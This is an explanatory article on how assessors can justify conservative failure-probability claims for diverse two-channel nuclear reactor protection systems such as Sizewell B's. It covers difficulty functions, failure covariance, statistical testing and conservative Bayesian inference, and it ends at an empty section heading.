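# Conservative reliability claims for diverse two-channel software systems

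## Two-channel protection systems and the number an assessor must justify

A protection system is equipment that brings an industrial plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. In a nuclear power station, it monitors temperatures, pressures and coolant flows, and if these stray outside safe limits it shuts down the chain reaction, or "trips" the reactor. Some stations have two such systems, built differently and connected so that either can trip the reactor on its own. Before the station may run, an assessor working for the operator or the regulator has to say how likely it is that both will fail to act the next time the reactor needs shutting down. The assessor usually knows something about each system separately, but nobody knows how strongly their failures are correlated. Since the 1980s, a small group of researchers, most of them in London, has been working out what failure probability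 an assessor can defend without knowing this.

A *demand* is an event that requires the system to act, such as a reactor fault that requires a shutdown. The two separately built subsystems are *channels*, A and B. A *1-out-of-2 system* acts correctly if at least one of its two channels does. A channel's *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that it fails on a demand drawn at random from those the plant meets in operation. The assessor must justify the *joint pfd*, the probability that A and B both fail on the same demand. For a 1-out-of-2 system, this is the pfd of the whole system. The joint pfd cannot exceed the pfd of the better channel, since every joint failure is also a failure of that channel, but how far below that it lies is hard to establish.

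Demands are "drawn at random" according to the *operational profile*, the list of probabilities with which different demands occur in real use. If a channel mishandles one kind of pipe break, its pfd is lower in a plant where such breaks are rare than in one where they are common. A pfd therefore always applies to a channel in a particular setting. It also covers only failures to act, so it does not measure how often a system trips a healthy reactor, which a 1-out-of-2 system may well do more often than a single channel.

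### Sizewell B

Much of the research began with Sizewell B, the only pressurised water reactor operating in the United Kingdom. It started generating in February 1995, and according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025), its operator hopes to keep it running until 2055, twenty years past the current closing date.

Its Primary Protection System runs on a large amount of software for a safety system. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) puts it at about 100,000 lines of code, plus roughly the same amount of configuration data. Some of the software serves safety, such as the functions that test the system's own hardware. Some is there because the design was made configurable so that future plants could reuse it, which made the code harder to analyse. The Secondary Protection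 System is hard-wired, needs no software and does much less. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) treats the pair as a 1-out-of-2 system, because a request from either one trips the reactor.

Nobody thought it plausible to argue that the primary system's 100,000 lines of code contained no mistakes, so the system needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd). The original requirement was a pfd of 10⁻⁴, or one failure in ten thousand demands. The inspectorate eventually accepted 10⁻³ after a sensitivity study showed that the risk from the plant would still be tolerable (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*).

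The 1-out-of-2 model does not fit Sizewell B perfectly. In June 1989 the energy minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary only against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The rarest demands therefore have only one channel, and a joint pfd applies only to the demands that both channels cover. In the theory, both channels are usually assumed to cover every demand.

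### Faults, failures and chance

A *fault* is a defect in the channel, and a *failure* is an event in which the channel does not do what it should when a demand arrives. A design fault is present from the time somebody writes or changes the design. Software does not wear out, so all its failures come from design faults. In principle, a program that fails on one exact demand will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault.

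Chance enters through the demands. Any finished program fails on some set of demands, and nobody can predict whether the next demand will be in that set. The pfd is the total probability, under the operational profile, of all the demands in the set. Littlewood and colleagues define a fault as the group of demands that a successful repair would change from failure to success. This definition is of little use to a programmer, but it makes clear that a fault matters in proportion to how often the plant meets the demands it affects. A subtle mistake may therefore contribute far more to the pfd than a glaring one.

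Duplication is the classic remedy for worn or broken components. Wilson's slides, *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*, show four parallel "guardlines" feeding a vote in the primary system, so one broken part need not stop a trip. Duplication does very little against a design fault, because the copy contains the same fault, and two identical programs given the same demand either both work or both fail. Copies can provide some protection when their inputs differ slightly. In one study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the software loosely in step, the second copy survived 82% of the failures that software caused. But that protection depends on chance differences in timing and internal state, and a mistake in the logic that decides when to trip a reactor may not be sensitive to either.

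Daly and Orme (1992) reported in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* that the reliability claim for each system was limited by the rate its assessors had assigned to common-mode failures, in which a single cause defeats several parts at once, and not by random component breakdowns.

### Building the channels differently

The usual defence is *design diversity*, which means building the channels differently so that they are less likely to share faults. Diversity is *natural* when separate teams work independently from the same requirements, and the project relies on them happening to make different mistakes. It is *forced* when the project imposes differences, for example in programming language, algorithm or test method. Strong cases of forced diversity include a pair in which one channel decides from temperature and the other from pressure, and software backed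 by hard wiring. Writing N versions costs roughly N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives this cost as a major reason why the idea stayed mostly within safety-critical work until language models made programs cheap and people began experimenting with it again.

Early advocates tended to assume that independently written programs would fail independently. The joint pfd would then be the product of the two channel pfds, so two channels, each with a pfd of 10⁻³, would give a system pfd of 10⁻⁶.

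*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, directly tested the assumption that separately developed programs fail independently. Working separately from one specification, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. All 27 programs then ran on a million randomly generated test cases. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates.

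One of the shared mistakes was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program also failed all 37 of those tests.

The programs were short, at most about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other applications. Advocates of the method criticized the experiment, in part for using students, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. The objection about students has some merit, though professionals share mistakes too. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a project in which experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each programmed a simple reactor protection system.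 Comparing the finished programs revealed no design or coding mistakes, but it did reveal faults caused by gaps and ambiguities in the requirements, and two of those faults were common to two versions.

### The difficulty function

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee at NASA had by then supplied an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagine all the programs that a given development process might produce, each with some probability of being the one that a team writes. For each demand *x*, they consider the probability that a program produced by this process fails on it. Later authors call this probability the *difficulty function*, θ(*x*).

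If two teams write programs A and B without any contact, the programs' failures on any particular demand *x* are independent, and both fail with probability θ(*x*)². But the assessor does not know which demand comes next, so the relevant probability is the average of θ² over the operational profile. This equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. If failures were independent over the whole profile, the probability would be just the square of the average. The variance is added to this, and it is zero only if every demand is equally difficult. It raises the probability of joint failure because a failure of A is evidence that the demand was hard, and B is also more likely to fail on a hard demand.

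Littlewood and colleagues give a toy example with five possible demands.

| Demand | Probability in operation | Difficulty θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.3 |

A single program fails with an average probability of 0.0058. If the two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.0058 squared, or about 0.000034. The actual average is 0.0037, about 110 times higher, because almost all the failures occur on two hard demands. When one program fails, the other fails on the same demand with probability 0.64. The numbers are contrived, and real difficulty may vary much less, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them.

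Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to forced diversity, where the two channels come from different development processes. Each process has its own difficulty function, so demands that are hard for one may be easy for the other. If the demands that are hard for process A tend to be easy for process B, the average pair fails together less often than it would if the channels failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this theoretical possibility for a real application. They expected difficulty under the two processes to be positively related in most cases, though less strongly than under a single process. Diversity still helps, but under these models an assessor cannot simply multiply the two channels' failure probabilities to get the probability that both fail.

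### Two kinds of uncertainty

Averages over hypothetical programs are of some use to a manager deciding how to build a system, but an assessor has to judge a particular pair of channels that already exists. That pair has a definite joint pfd, but nobody knows its value.

Littlewood and Rushby use a coin to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty involved. Even if the coin is known to be fair, nobody can predict the next toss. This is *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance and can't be removed by study. If the coin may be bent, the probability of heads is also uncertain. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge and shrinks as the tosses accumulate. For a protection system, the next demand corresponds to the toss and the pfd corresponds to the coin's bias.

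Bayesian inference deals with the epistemic part. The assessor assigns probabilities to the possible values of the pfd before seeing the test evidence (the *prior*) and revises them afterwards (the *posterior*). Suppose an assessor is sure that a channel's pfd is either 10⁻³ or 10⁻² and thinks the two equally likely. The channel then handles 300 test demands, drawn from the operational profile, without a failure. The probability of this is 0.999³⁰⁰, about 0.74, if the pfd is 10⁻³, and 0.99³⁰⁰, about 0.05, if it is 10⁻². Weighting these by the prior and rescaling them to sum to one gives a posterior of 94% for 10⁻³ and 6% for 10⁻². The chance of failure on the next demand, averaged over the assessor's beliefs, drops from 0.0055 to about 0.0016.

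Two-fifths of that 0.0016 comes from the 6% probability that remains on the worse value. The result also depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who had begun with 90% on the worse value would still have 37% on it after the same 300 tests. With two channels the problem is harder, because the assessor needs a prior for three unknowns together (the pfd of A, the pfd of B and the joint pfd), and there is very little experience to base it on.

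### Who did the work, and why

In the early 1990s, Bev Littlewood, who directed the Centre for Software Reliability at City University in London, became involved in the difficulties of assessing the Sizewell B protection system. Ministers told Parliament (Hansard, *Sizewell B*) that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to using the primary system's software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case, meaning a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

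In March 1995, a month after the reactor began generating, a government advisory committee on nuclear safety set up a study group on safety-critical computers, chaired by Littlewood. Robin Bloomfield of Adelard, a London consultancy in the same field, was a member. In its 1998 report, the group encouraged further work on diversity, but said that claims of extremely high reliability were "not believable" if they rested on complete independence between software systems. The group asked for research into how to evaluate how dependent the systems are in a particular case.

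The nuclear industry was by then paying for such research. Scottish Nuclear, later part of British Energy, funded a project called DISPO (Diverse Software Project) at City and Bristol universities, and a UK research council funded a sister project at City and Newcastle. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, summarise the results of both. They say that diversity improves reliability, but that knowing it is present "brings no quantifiable advantage during assessment" unless somebody tests the whole system extensively. Most of the later methods are meant to give assessors that advantage. Peter Popov and Lorenzo Strigini developed many of them at City with Littlewood. Peter Bishop worked on the problem at Adelard, and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, joined the work.

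Future plants may not have the hard-wired second channel that made Sizewell B comparatively easy to defend. Littlewood and Rushby already assumed in 2012 that both channels would contain software. A later University of Bristol project, *Reliability Limits of Programmable Protection Systems*, set out to explore whether anyone could justify a reactor whose control and protection systems were all programmable. It was part of the UK government's Nuclear Innovation Programme.

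## What the two channels' own failure rates do and do not show

Suppose an assessor has a sound figure for each channel's pfd but no other information about the pair. Call the set of demands on which a channel fails its *failure region*. *The Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 2001) defines the joint pfd as the total probability of the demands that lie in both regions. The two channel figures give the probability of each region, but not of their overlap.

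### The range of possible values

Write pA and pB for the two channel pfds. The joint pfd is at most the smaller of the two. There is also a lower limit, because two large regions may not fit side by side. If one channel failed on 70% of demands and the other on 60%, they would have to fail together on at least 30%. In general:

max(0, pA + pB − 1) ≤ joint pfd ≤ min(pA, pB)

Protection channels fail so rarely that pA + pB is far below 1, and the lower limit is simply zero.

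When two channels each have a pfd of 10⁻³, their joint pfd depends on how much their failure regions overlap. If the regions are disjoint, the system never fails. If the channels fail independently, the joint pfd is the product, 10⁻⁶. If the regions are identical, the second channel never helps, and the joint pfd is 10⁻³.

A less extreme case is easier to imagine in a real plant. Suppose both channels fail only within the same difficult 1% of demands, perhaps the accidents that develop fastest. Within that 1%, each channel fails one time in ten, independently of the other. Each channel's pfd is then 0.01 × 0.1, which is still 10⁻³. The joint pfd is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying the two channels' pfds.

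| How the failures fall | Joint pfd | Chance that B fails when A has failed |
|---|---|---|
| On different demands | 0 | 0 |
| Independently | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Within the same 1% of demands | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10 |
| On exactly the same demands | 10⁻³ | certain |

Tests of channel A alone and channel B alone, however long, could not distinguish these four systems, because the channel pfds are the same in all of them. The pair's pfd can be as high as that of the better channel, but no higher. An assessor who knows only the channel pfds can therefore claim 10⁻³ for the pair, the same as for one channel alone. If the channels had pfds of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², the safe claim would be 10⁻⁴, and improving the worse channel to 10⁻³ would not change it. To claim a lower pfd, the assessor needs information about the overlap between the channels' failures, such as how each channel performs on different classes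 of demand.

### Covariance across demands

Littlewood and colleagues give an exact expression for the gap between the product of the two channels' pfds and the true joint pfd in their 2001 review of diversity models. Let ωA(*x*) be 1 if a finished channel A fails on demand *x* and 0 if it does not, and define ωB(*x*) in the same way for B. The averages of ωA and ωB over the operational profile are pA and pB. The product ωA(*x*)ωB(*x*) is 1 only if both channels fail on *x*, so its average is the joint pfd.

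The *covariance* of the two functions is the average of (ωA − pA)(ωB − pB). It is positive if the channels tend to fail on the same demands and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. Multiplying out the brackets and averaging each term gives the joint pfd, minus pA·pB, minus pA·pB again, plus pA·pB. Two of these terms cancel, so the covariance equals the joint pfd minus pA·pB. Rearranged:

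joint pfd = pA·pB + covariance

Eckhardt and Lee's formula has the same form, but it averages over programs that a process might have produced. This one applies to two particular channels and needs no assumption about their development. Anyone able to calculate the covariance directly would already know the joint pfd, but the formula is useful because it shows that an assessor who multiplies the two pfds leaves out the covariance.

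In the example with the awkward 1% of demands, each channel's failure rate on those demands is 0.1, which is 0.099 above its overall average of 0.001. On the other 99% the rate is zero, which is 0.001 below the average. The covariance is therefore 0.01 × 0.099² + 0.99 × 0.001² = 0.000099. Adding the product of the two channels' average rates, 0.000001, gives the joint pfd of 0.0001.

Littlewood and colleagues show that the covariance always splits into two parts, one from differences between classes of demand and the other from dependence within each class. The example has only the first part, because the channels fail independently inside the awkward 1%. With real software, Littlewood and colleagues would usually expect the second part to be positive too, since demands of one kind tend to pose similar problems to both sets of designers.

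Covariance can be positive even if the two teams made different mistakes or none. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) describes a reactor protection system in which some types of demand required more equipment to work than others. The more equipment a channel needs, the more likely it is that some of it has broken down. If the same types of demand call for a lot of equipment in both channels, the probability that the channels fail together is higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities, even when no single breakdown affects both.

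Covariance that looks negligible can matter a great deal when the pfds are small. The correlation between the two channels' failures in the example is about 0.1, which many fields would consider weak, but it multiplies the joint pfd by a hundred. A correlation of 0.001 would be enough to double the joint pfd. If each channel has a pfd of 10⁻³, an assessor who claims the product can be too pessimistic by at most one failure in a million demands, but too optimistic by almost one in a thousand.

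### Independence as one point on a spectrum

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, place every pair of channels on a spectrum from disjoint failure regions to identical ones. They suggest measuring a pair's position by the ratio of its joint pfd to the product pA·pB, which equals 1 only when the channels fail independently. The more reliable the channels are, the larger the factor by which their joint pfd can exceed the product. The ratio can be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 for two channels with pfds of 10⁻³, and from 0 to 10,000 for two channels with pfds of 10⁻⁴.

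An assessor does not know the ratio for a particular pair and can only hold beliefs about it. Littlewood and Povyakalo think it reasonable to be 90% sure that the ratio is no greater than 1, a condition they call *not worse than independence*, but not to be 90% sure that it is exactly 1. The first belief covers a range of values, including those of every pair that does better than independence, while the second puts nearly all the assessor's confidence on a single value and almost none on the values close to it. An assessor who presents the product of two pfds as a safe upper limit needs only the weaker condition, but still has to justify it.

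There is a structural reason to expect exact independence in one situation. Bishop and colleagues point out that if either channel is equally likely to fail on every demand, the covariance is zero whatever the other channel does. A hardware channel might come close to this if its only failures were random breakdowns and every demand put the same stress on the same parts. A finished program with faults can't be equally likely to fail on every demand, because it fails on some and succeeds on the rest. For two such programs to be exactly independent, the probability of a demand falling in both failure regions would have to equal pA·pB, and nothing in separate development pushes it towards that value.

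Some engineers accept that the channels may be dependent and hope that cautious figures for each channel will compensate. Others would prefer to set an upper limit on the correlation itself. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) reported in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* that research had found no simple way to do this. They accepted that a particular system might well achieve independence or better, but said this was difficult to establish before the system went into service.

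### The average pair and the pair being licensed

Much of the evidence about diversity concerns averages over the pairs of programs that a development process might produce, but a licence applies to one pair. Salako and Strigini (2013) write in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that one can say very little in advance about a specific pair. Some pairs share no failure-causing demand, while in others one program fails on every demand that causes the other to fail.

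The toy example with five demands makes the difference concrete. The difficulties in it come from a population of just four possible programs. Program 1 fails on demands 2 and 4, programs 2 and 3 both fail on demands 3 and 4, and program 4 fails only on demand 5. A team has a 10% chance of writing program 1, 20% for program 2, 40% for program 3 and 30% for program 4. The average pair has a joint pfd of 0.0037, but this is what two separate teams might actually deliver:

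| Programs written by the two teams | Chance | Joint pfd |
|---|---|---|
| Program 4 and any of the others | 42% | 0 |
| Each team writes program 2 or 3 | 36% | 0.0085 |
| Program 1, and program 2 or 3 | 12% | 0.0045 |
| Program 4 twice | 9% | 0.0005 |
| Program 1 twice | 1% | 0.0055 |

No pair of channels has the average value. The most likely outcome is a system that never fails, and the next most likely is one in which the second channel brings no benefit. An assessor who knew every program in the population and all their probabilities, which is far more than anyone knows in practice, would still not know which of these systems they were assessing.

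The average joint pfd doesn't show whether most pairs do better or worse than they would if their failures were independent. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, note that the average can exceed the product even when most pairs have negative or zero correlation, because a minority of bad pairs is enough to raise it. They also show that if two teams work separately under the same process, and no demand has a difficulty above some value, the average joint pfd is at most that value times the average pfd of a single program. With a highest difficulty of 0.1 and an average pfd of 10⁻³, the limit is 10⁻⁴, the same figure as in the example with the awkward 1%. But a particular pair from that process may still have identical failure regions and a joint pfd of 10⁻³. Bishop and Strigini add that nobody yet has a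 credible way to estimate the difficulties for a specific safety application.

Experimental averages can also give conflicting predictions for other systems, as *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) illustrates with Knight and Leveson's data. The programs in that experiment came from two universities. Pairs with one program from each had an average joint pfd of 1.09 × 10⁻⁵, which is 30 times worse than the product of the two groups' average pfds and 64 times better than the average pfd of a single program. These two ratios cannot both apply elsewhere, although people have quoted ratios like them as a guide to what diversity will achieve. If better development made the programs from each university 100 times more reliable, the first ratio would give an average joint pfd of about 10⁻⁹ and the second about 10⁻⁷. Popov and colleagues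 know of no theory that would justify choosing either.

For a decision about one system, the probability that its joint pfd meets the requirement is more relevant than the average joint pfd, and it depends on how widely pairs vary around that average. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical process in which adding a second channel only halves the average pfd, from 10⁻³ to 0.5 × 10⁻³, but the pfd that an assessor could claim with 99% confidence improves tenfold, from 10⁻² to 10⁻³. This could happen if the best programs all shared the same few faults while the extra faults in the worse programs were scattered over different demands. The average understates the benefit of diversity in this example, but may overstate it in others.

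Knowledge about averages can still inform the assessor's prior. But when that prior is spread over outcomes as different as 0 and 0.0085, the assessor needs evidence about the pair itself to tell which one applies.

### Different sensors and different physical variables

Some engineers have hoped to avoid the problem by making the channels differ in what they measure. In *functional diversity* the channels use different inputs, such as temperature and pressure, and often different actuators and physical principles. The two teams then have different problems to solve, so they have less opportunity to make the same mistake. The argument for independence is that if a thorough analysis of the design finds nothing that could make both channels fail, such as a shared software module, any remaining failures are unrelated and the assessor may multiply the pfds. A correction factor can allow for any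 shared cause that the analysts still suspect.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999), in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, reply by granting the premise in its strongest form, that on any given demand, with pressure *p* and temperature *t*, the failure of one channel has no bearing on whether the other fails. The probability that both fail on that demand is then the difficulty of *p* for the pressure channel times the difficulty of *t* for the temperature channel. But the joint pfd is the average of this product over all demands, which equals the product of the two averages only if the two difficulties are uncorrelated across demands. The difficulties would be uncorrelated if pressure and temperature varied independently, but in a real plant they don't, because one accident disturbs both.

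The plant's behaviour can change the joint pfd of the same two programs by a factor of 100. Suppose the pressure channel fails one time in ten when the pressure changes unusually fast, and never otherwise. Such changes happen in 1% of demands. Suppose the same is true of the temperature channel and fast changes in temperature. Each channel then has a pfd of 10⁻³. If the two kinds of fast change occur independently, they coincide in one demand in 10,000, and the joint pfd is 10⁻⁶. If the same accidents cause both, they coincide in one demand in 100, and the joint pfd is 10⁻⁴.

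So even a thorough search that finds no shared components cannot establish independence, because part of the dependence comes from the demands. Littlewood and colleagues accept that the covariance could be negative. Accidents that are hard to recognise from temperature might stand out clearly in the pressure readings, and the two channels would then fail together less often than if they were independent. They thought negative covariance would be even harder to justify to a regulator than independence. Their argument does not establish how large the covariance is in any actual plant, and it may be small for well-chosen variables.

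They still regard functional diversity as good practice and a likely route to high reliability. It is also justified separately for hardware, because different sensors and transmission lines are less likely to fail together. But it doesn't provide a figure for the joint pfd. To them, working out how dependent two functionally diverse channels are seems as hard as assessing the whole system from scratch, since both require enough evidence about coincident failures to estimate their frequency.

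## Testing the pair as a single unit

Testing the complete system avoids the need to know in advance how often both channels fail on the same demand. The testers present demands drawn at random from the operational profile and record only whether at least one channel acted. The proportion of failed tests estimates the joint pfd directly, however strongly the channels' failures are correlated. Drawing conclusions from the system's outcomes alone is called *black-box inference*.

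For a safety system the usual result is no failures at all, and the assessor has to decide what that is worth. If the joint pfd is *p* and the tests are independent, the system passes *N* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. To claim with confidence *C* that the joint pfd is below *p*, the assessor needs enough tests that a system as bad as *p* would have had at most a 1 − *C* chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − *p*)^*N* equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives:

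*N* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the number of tests needed is about 3/*p* for 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* for 99%.

| Bound on the joint pfd | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | Time for 99%, at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 1 month |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 11 months |
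| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 9 years |

The formula is the same for a single channel as for a pair, so the assessor can claim no credit for the second channel. Even if two channels with pfds of 10⁻³ failed independently, demonstrating their joint pfd of 10⁻⁶ this way would take a thousand times as many tests as demonstrating 10⁻³ for one of them.

### How many tests people have run

*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the software of Sizewell B's primary protection system was tested on 5,000 simulated demands. The aim was to support a pfd of 10⁻³ at the regulator's recommended 99% confidence, which requires 4,603 failure-free tests. The regulator had licensed the reactor before these tests, based on the development process and extensive analysis of the code.

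For the UK EPR, a later reactor design, EDF and AREVA proposed 5,000 tests on the protection equipment and offered to look into running 50,000 on a simulator as a research activity. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still expected 50,000. With no failures, 50,000 tests would support a bound of 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence, and 5,000 would support a bound of 9.2 × 10⁻⁴.

Campaigns of this size are feasible because a protection system normally resets after each trip. If its response doesn't depend on how long it has been waiting, testers can run more demands in weeks than a plant would meet in thousands of years. By contrast, a flight control system works continuously, and some aircraft functions have a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Demonstrating that rate with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion failure-free hours, more than 500,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini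 (1993), among others, concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that nobody could convincingly claim high confidence in figures like this. A joint pfd of 10⁻⁶ is a much easier target, but still far beyond what any of the nuclear campaigns above could demonstrate.

### Adding one prior belief

The calculation so far ignores everything the assessor knew before the tests. In some of the discussion at Sizewell B, the argument was roughly that reasonable confidence in a pfd better than 10⁻⁴ justified treating a weaker claim of 10⁻³ as true. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) asked whether such reasoning could ever be sound in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. Their answer became known as *conservative Bayesian inference*.

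A full Bayesian prior needs a probability for every possible range of pfd, and experts find it hard to give even one or two. The method of Bishop and colleagues needs only one, such as 90% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

Before any testing, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁴, the highest value the belief allows, and the remaining 10% at a pfd of 1, a system that always fails. The average is 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1, or about 0.1. In general, if an assessor has doubt *d* that the pfd is at most *y*, the average is *y*(1 − *d*) + *d*, which can never be smaller than *d*. On prior belief alone, an assessor making the Sizewell argument would have to be 99.91% sure that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ to treat 10⁻³ as true.

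Testing changes this quickly, because a single success rules out a pfd of 1. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior after *N* failure-free demands still has two points, with the 90% at *y* as before and the 10% at some value *z*. The posterior mean is:

[(1 − *d*)(1 − *y*)^*N* · *y* + *d*(1 − *z*)^*N* · *z*] / [(1 − *d*)(1 − *y*)^*N* + *d*(1 − *z*)^*N*]

The worst *z* is the one that gives the highest mean after testing. The tests would almost certainly have exposed a very high *z*, and a *z* close to *y* would barely raise the mean. After 10,000 failure-free demands, the worst value is about 2.04 × 10⁻⁴. A system with that value has a 13% chance of passing all the tests, compared with 37% for a system at 10⁻⁴. Updating the prior with these chances leaves 3.8% probability on the worse value and 96.2% on the better one. The mean is then 1.04 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a thousandth of its value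 before testing.

Much of the improvement comes early in testing. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who is 99% sure that the pfd is below 5 × 10⁻⁴ can claim a pfd of 0.0105 before testing and 0.00057 after 50 successes.

But the claim never gets below the *y* that the assessor first stated, however many tests the system passes, because the worst-case prior puts no probability below *y*. Bishop and colleagues accept that a real expert would find this too pessimistic. The assessor could state a second, lower point, but people are poor at judging such small probabilities. If the assessor instead believes there is some chance that the system contains no faults, the worst-case mean keeps falling towards zero as the system passes more tests. This is a different kind of belief, resting on the system's simplicity and formal proof, and not every system can support it.

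### A mean is not a confidence bound

The posterior mean of the pfd is the probability that the system fails on the next demand, averaged over the assessor's uncertainty. It is the right number to multiply by the frequency of demands when calculating the risk from a plant. A 99% confidence bound is a value that the pfd is unlikely to exceed. In the classical calculation, the 99% describes the test, which a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 1% chance of passing. In a Bayesian calculation, it is the assessor's probability, after the tests, that the pfd is below the bound.

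The belief used above, 90% confidence in 10⁻⁴, can produce either kind of figure. For a bound, the worst prior puts the remaining 10% of probability just above the claimed bound. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews this construction and then extends it.

| Failure-free tests | Worst-case posterior mean | Worst-case 99% bound, same belief | 99% bound from tests alone |
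|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻² | 4.5 × 10⁻² |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 10,000 | 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 1.004 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

After 1,000 tests, the mean looks more than thirty times better than the bound from tests alone, but most of that gap arises because one is a mean and the other a 99% bound. The prior belief improves the 99% bound by less than a factor of two. By 100,000 tests, the belief gives a worse result than tests alone, because under the worst prior the pfd still cannot be below 10⁻⁴.

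The mean pfd can be larger than the 99% bound. An assessor who assigns 99.5% probability to a pfd of 10⁻⁶ and 0.5% to a system that always fails has a 99% bound of 10⁻⁶ but a mean of about 0.005. The bound leaves out the 0.5% chance that the system always fails, which accounts for nearly all the risk.

Published comparisons sometimes set a mean against a bound. Littlewood and Povyakalo compare a posterior mean of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ with a black-box 99% bound of 2.65 × 10⁻³ for the same 2,000 successes. The standard formula gives 2.3 × 10⁻³ for that bound. Their mean also relies on beliefs about dependence. A fairer comparison would be with a black-box mean. With a uniform prior on the pfd from 0 to 1, the mean after *N* successes is 1/(*N* + 2), or 5 × 10⁻⁴ here. The improvement is then about 24-fold instead of more than a hundredfold.

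A prior that is worst for one quantity need not be worst for another. If the assessor wants the probability of no failures in the next *m* demands, raising (1 − the worst-case mean pfd) to the power *m* gives a figure that is safe but lower than necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive a conservative value for this probability directly, for an assessor who can state probabilities for several ranges of pfd and may have seen some failures. They stress that a result is conservative only relative to a particular claim, body of evidence and statistical model.

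### Testing the channels separately

The whole system cannot always be tested together. At both Sizewell B and the UK EPR under construction at Hinkley Point C, only one component's hardware could be made available. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore worked out what can be inferred about the system from failure-free tests of its separate components, without assuming that the components fail independently.

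For a 1-out-of-2 system, *N* failure-free tests of individual channels support the same bound as *N* failure-free tests of the pair, however the tests are divided between A and B. If the joint pfd is *q*, each channel's own pfd is at least *q*, so the probability of passing all *N* tests is at most (1 − *q*)^*N*, the expression from which the black-box formula was derived.

The testers must draw the demands for the two channels separately. With 5,000 demands for A and another 5,000 for B, the assessor can count 10,000 tests. If both channels get the same 5,000 demands, the assessor can count only 5,000, because if none of those demands triggers a shared fault in A, none will trigger it in B either.

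If a voting system needs two of its three channels to work, a fault shared by any two can defeat it, and in the worst case those are the two with the fewest tests. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests and 95% confidence. With different software in each channel, the bound is 0.0015 if the testers divide the tests equally, but 0.015 if they give 100 to each of two channels and 2,800 to the third. With identical software it is 0.0010 however the tests are divided, because a test of one copy is a test of all three. The bounds for different software are higher because the calculation allows for the worst pattern of shared faults, not because diversity makes the system less reliable. Bishop and Povyakalo thought it would take further research to justify assuming anything better.

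### When the test demands are wrong

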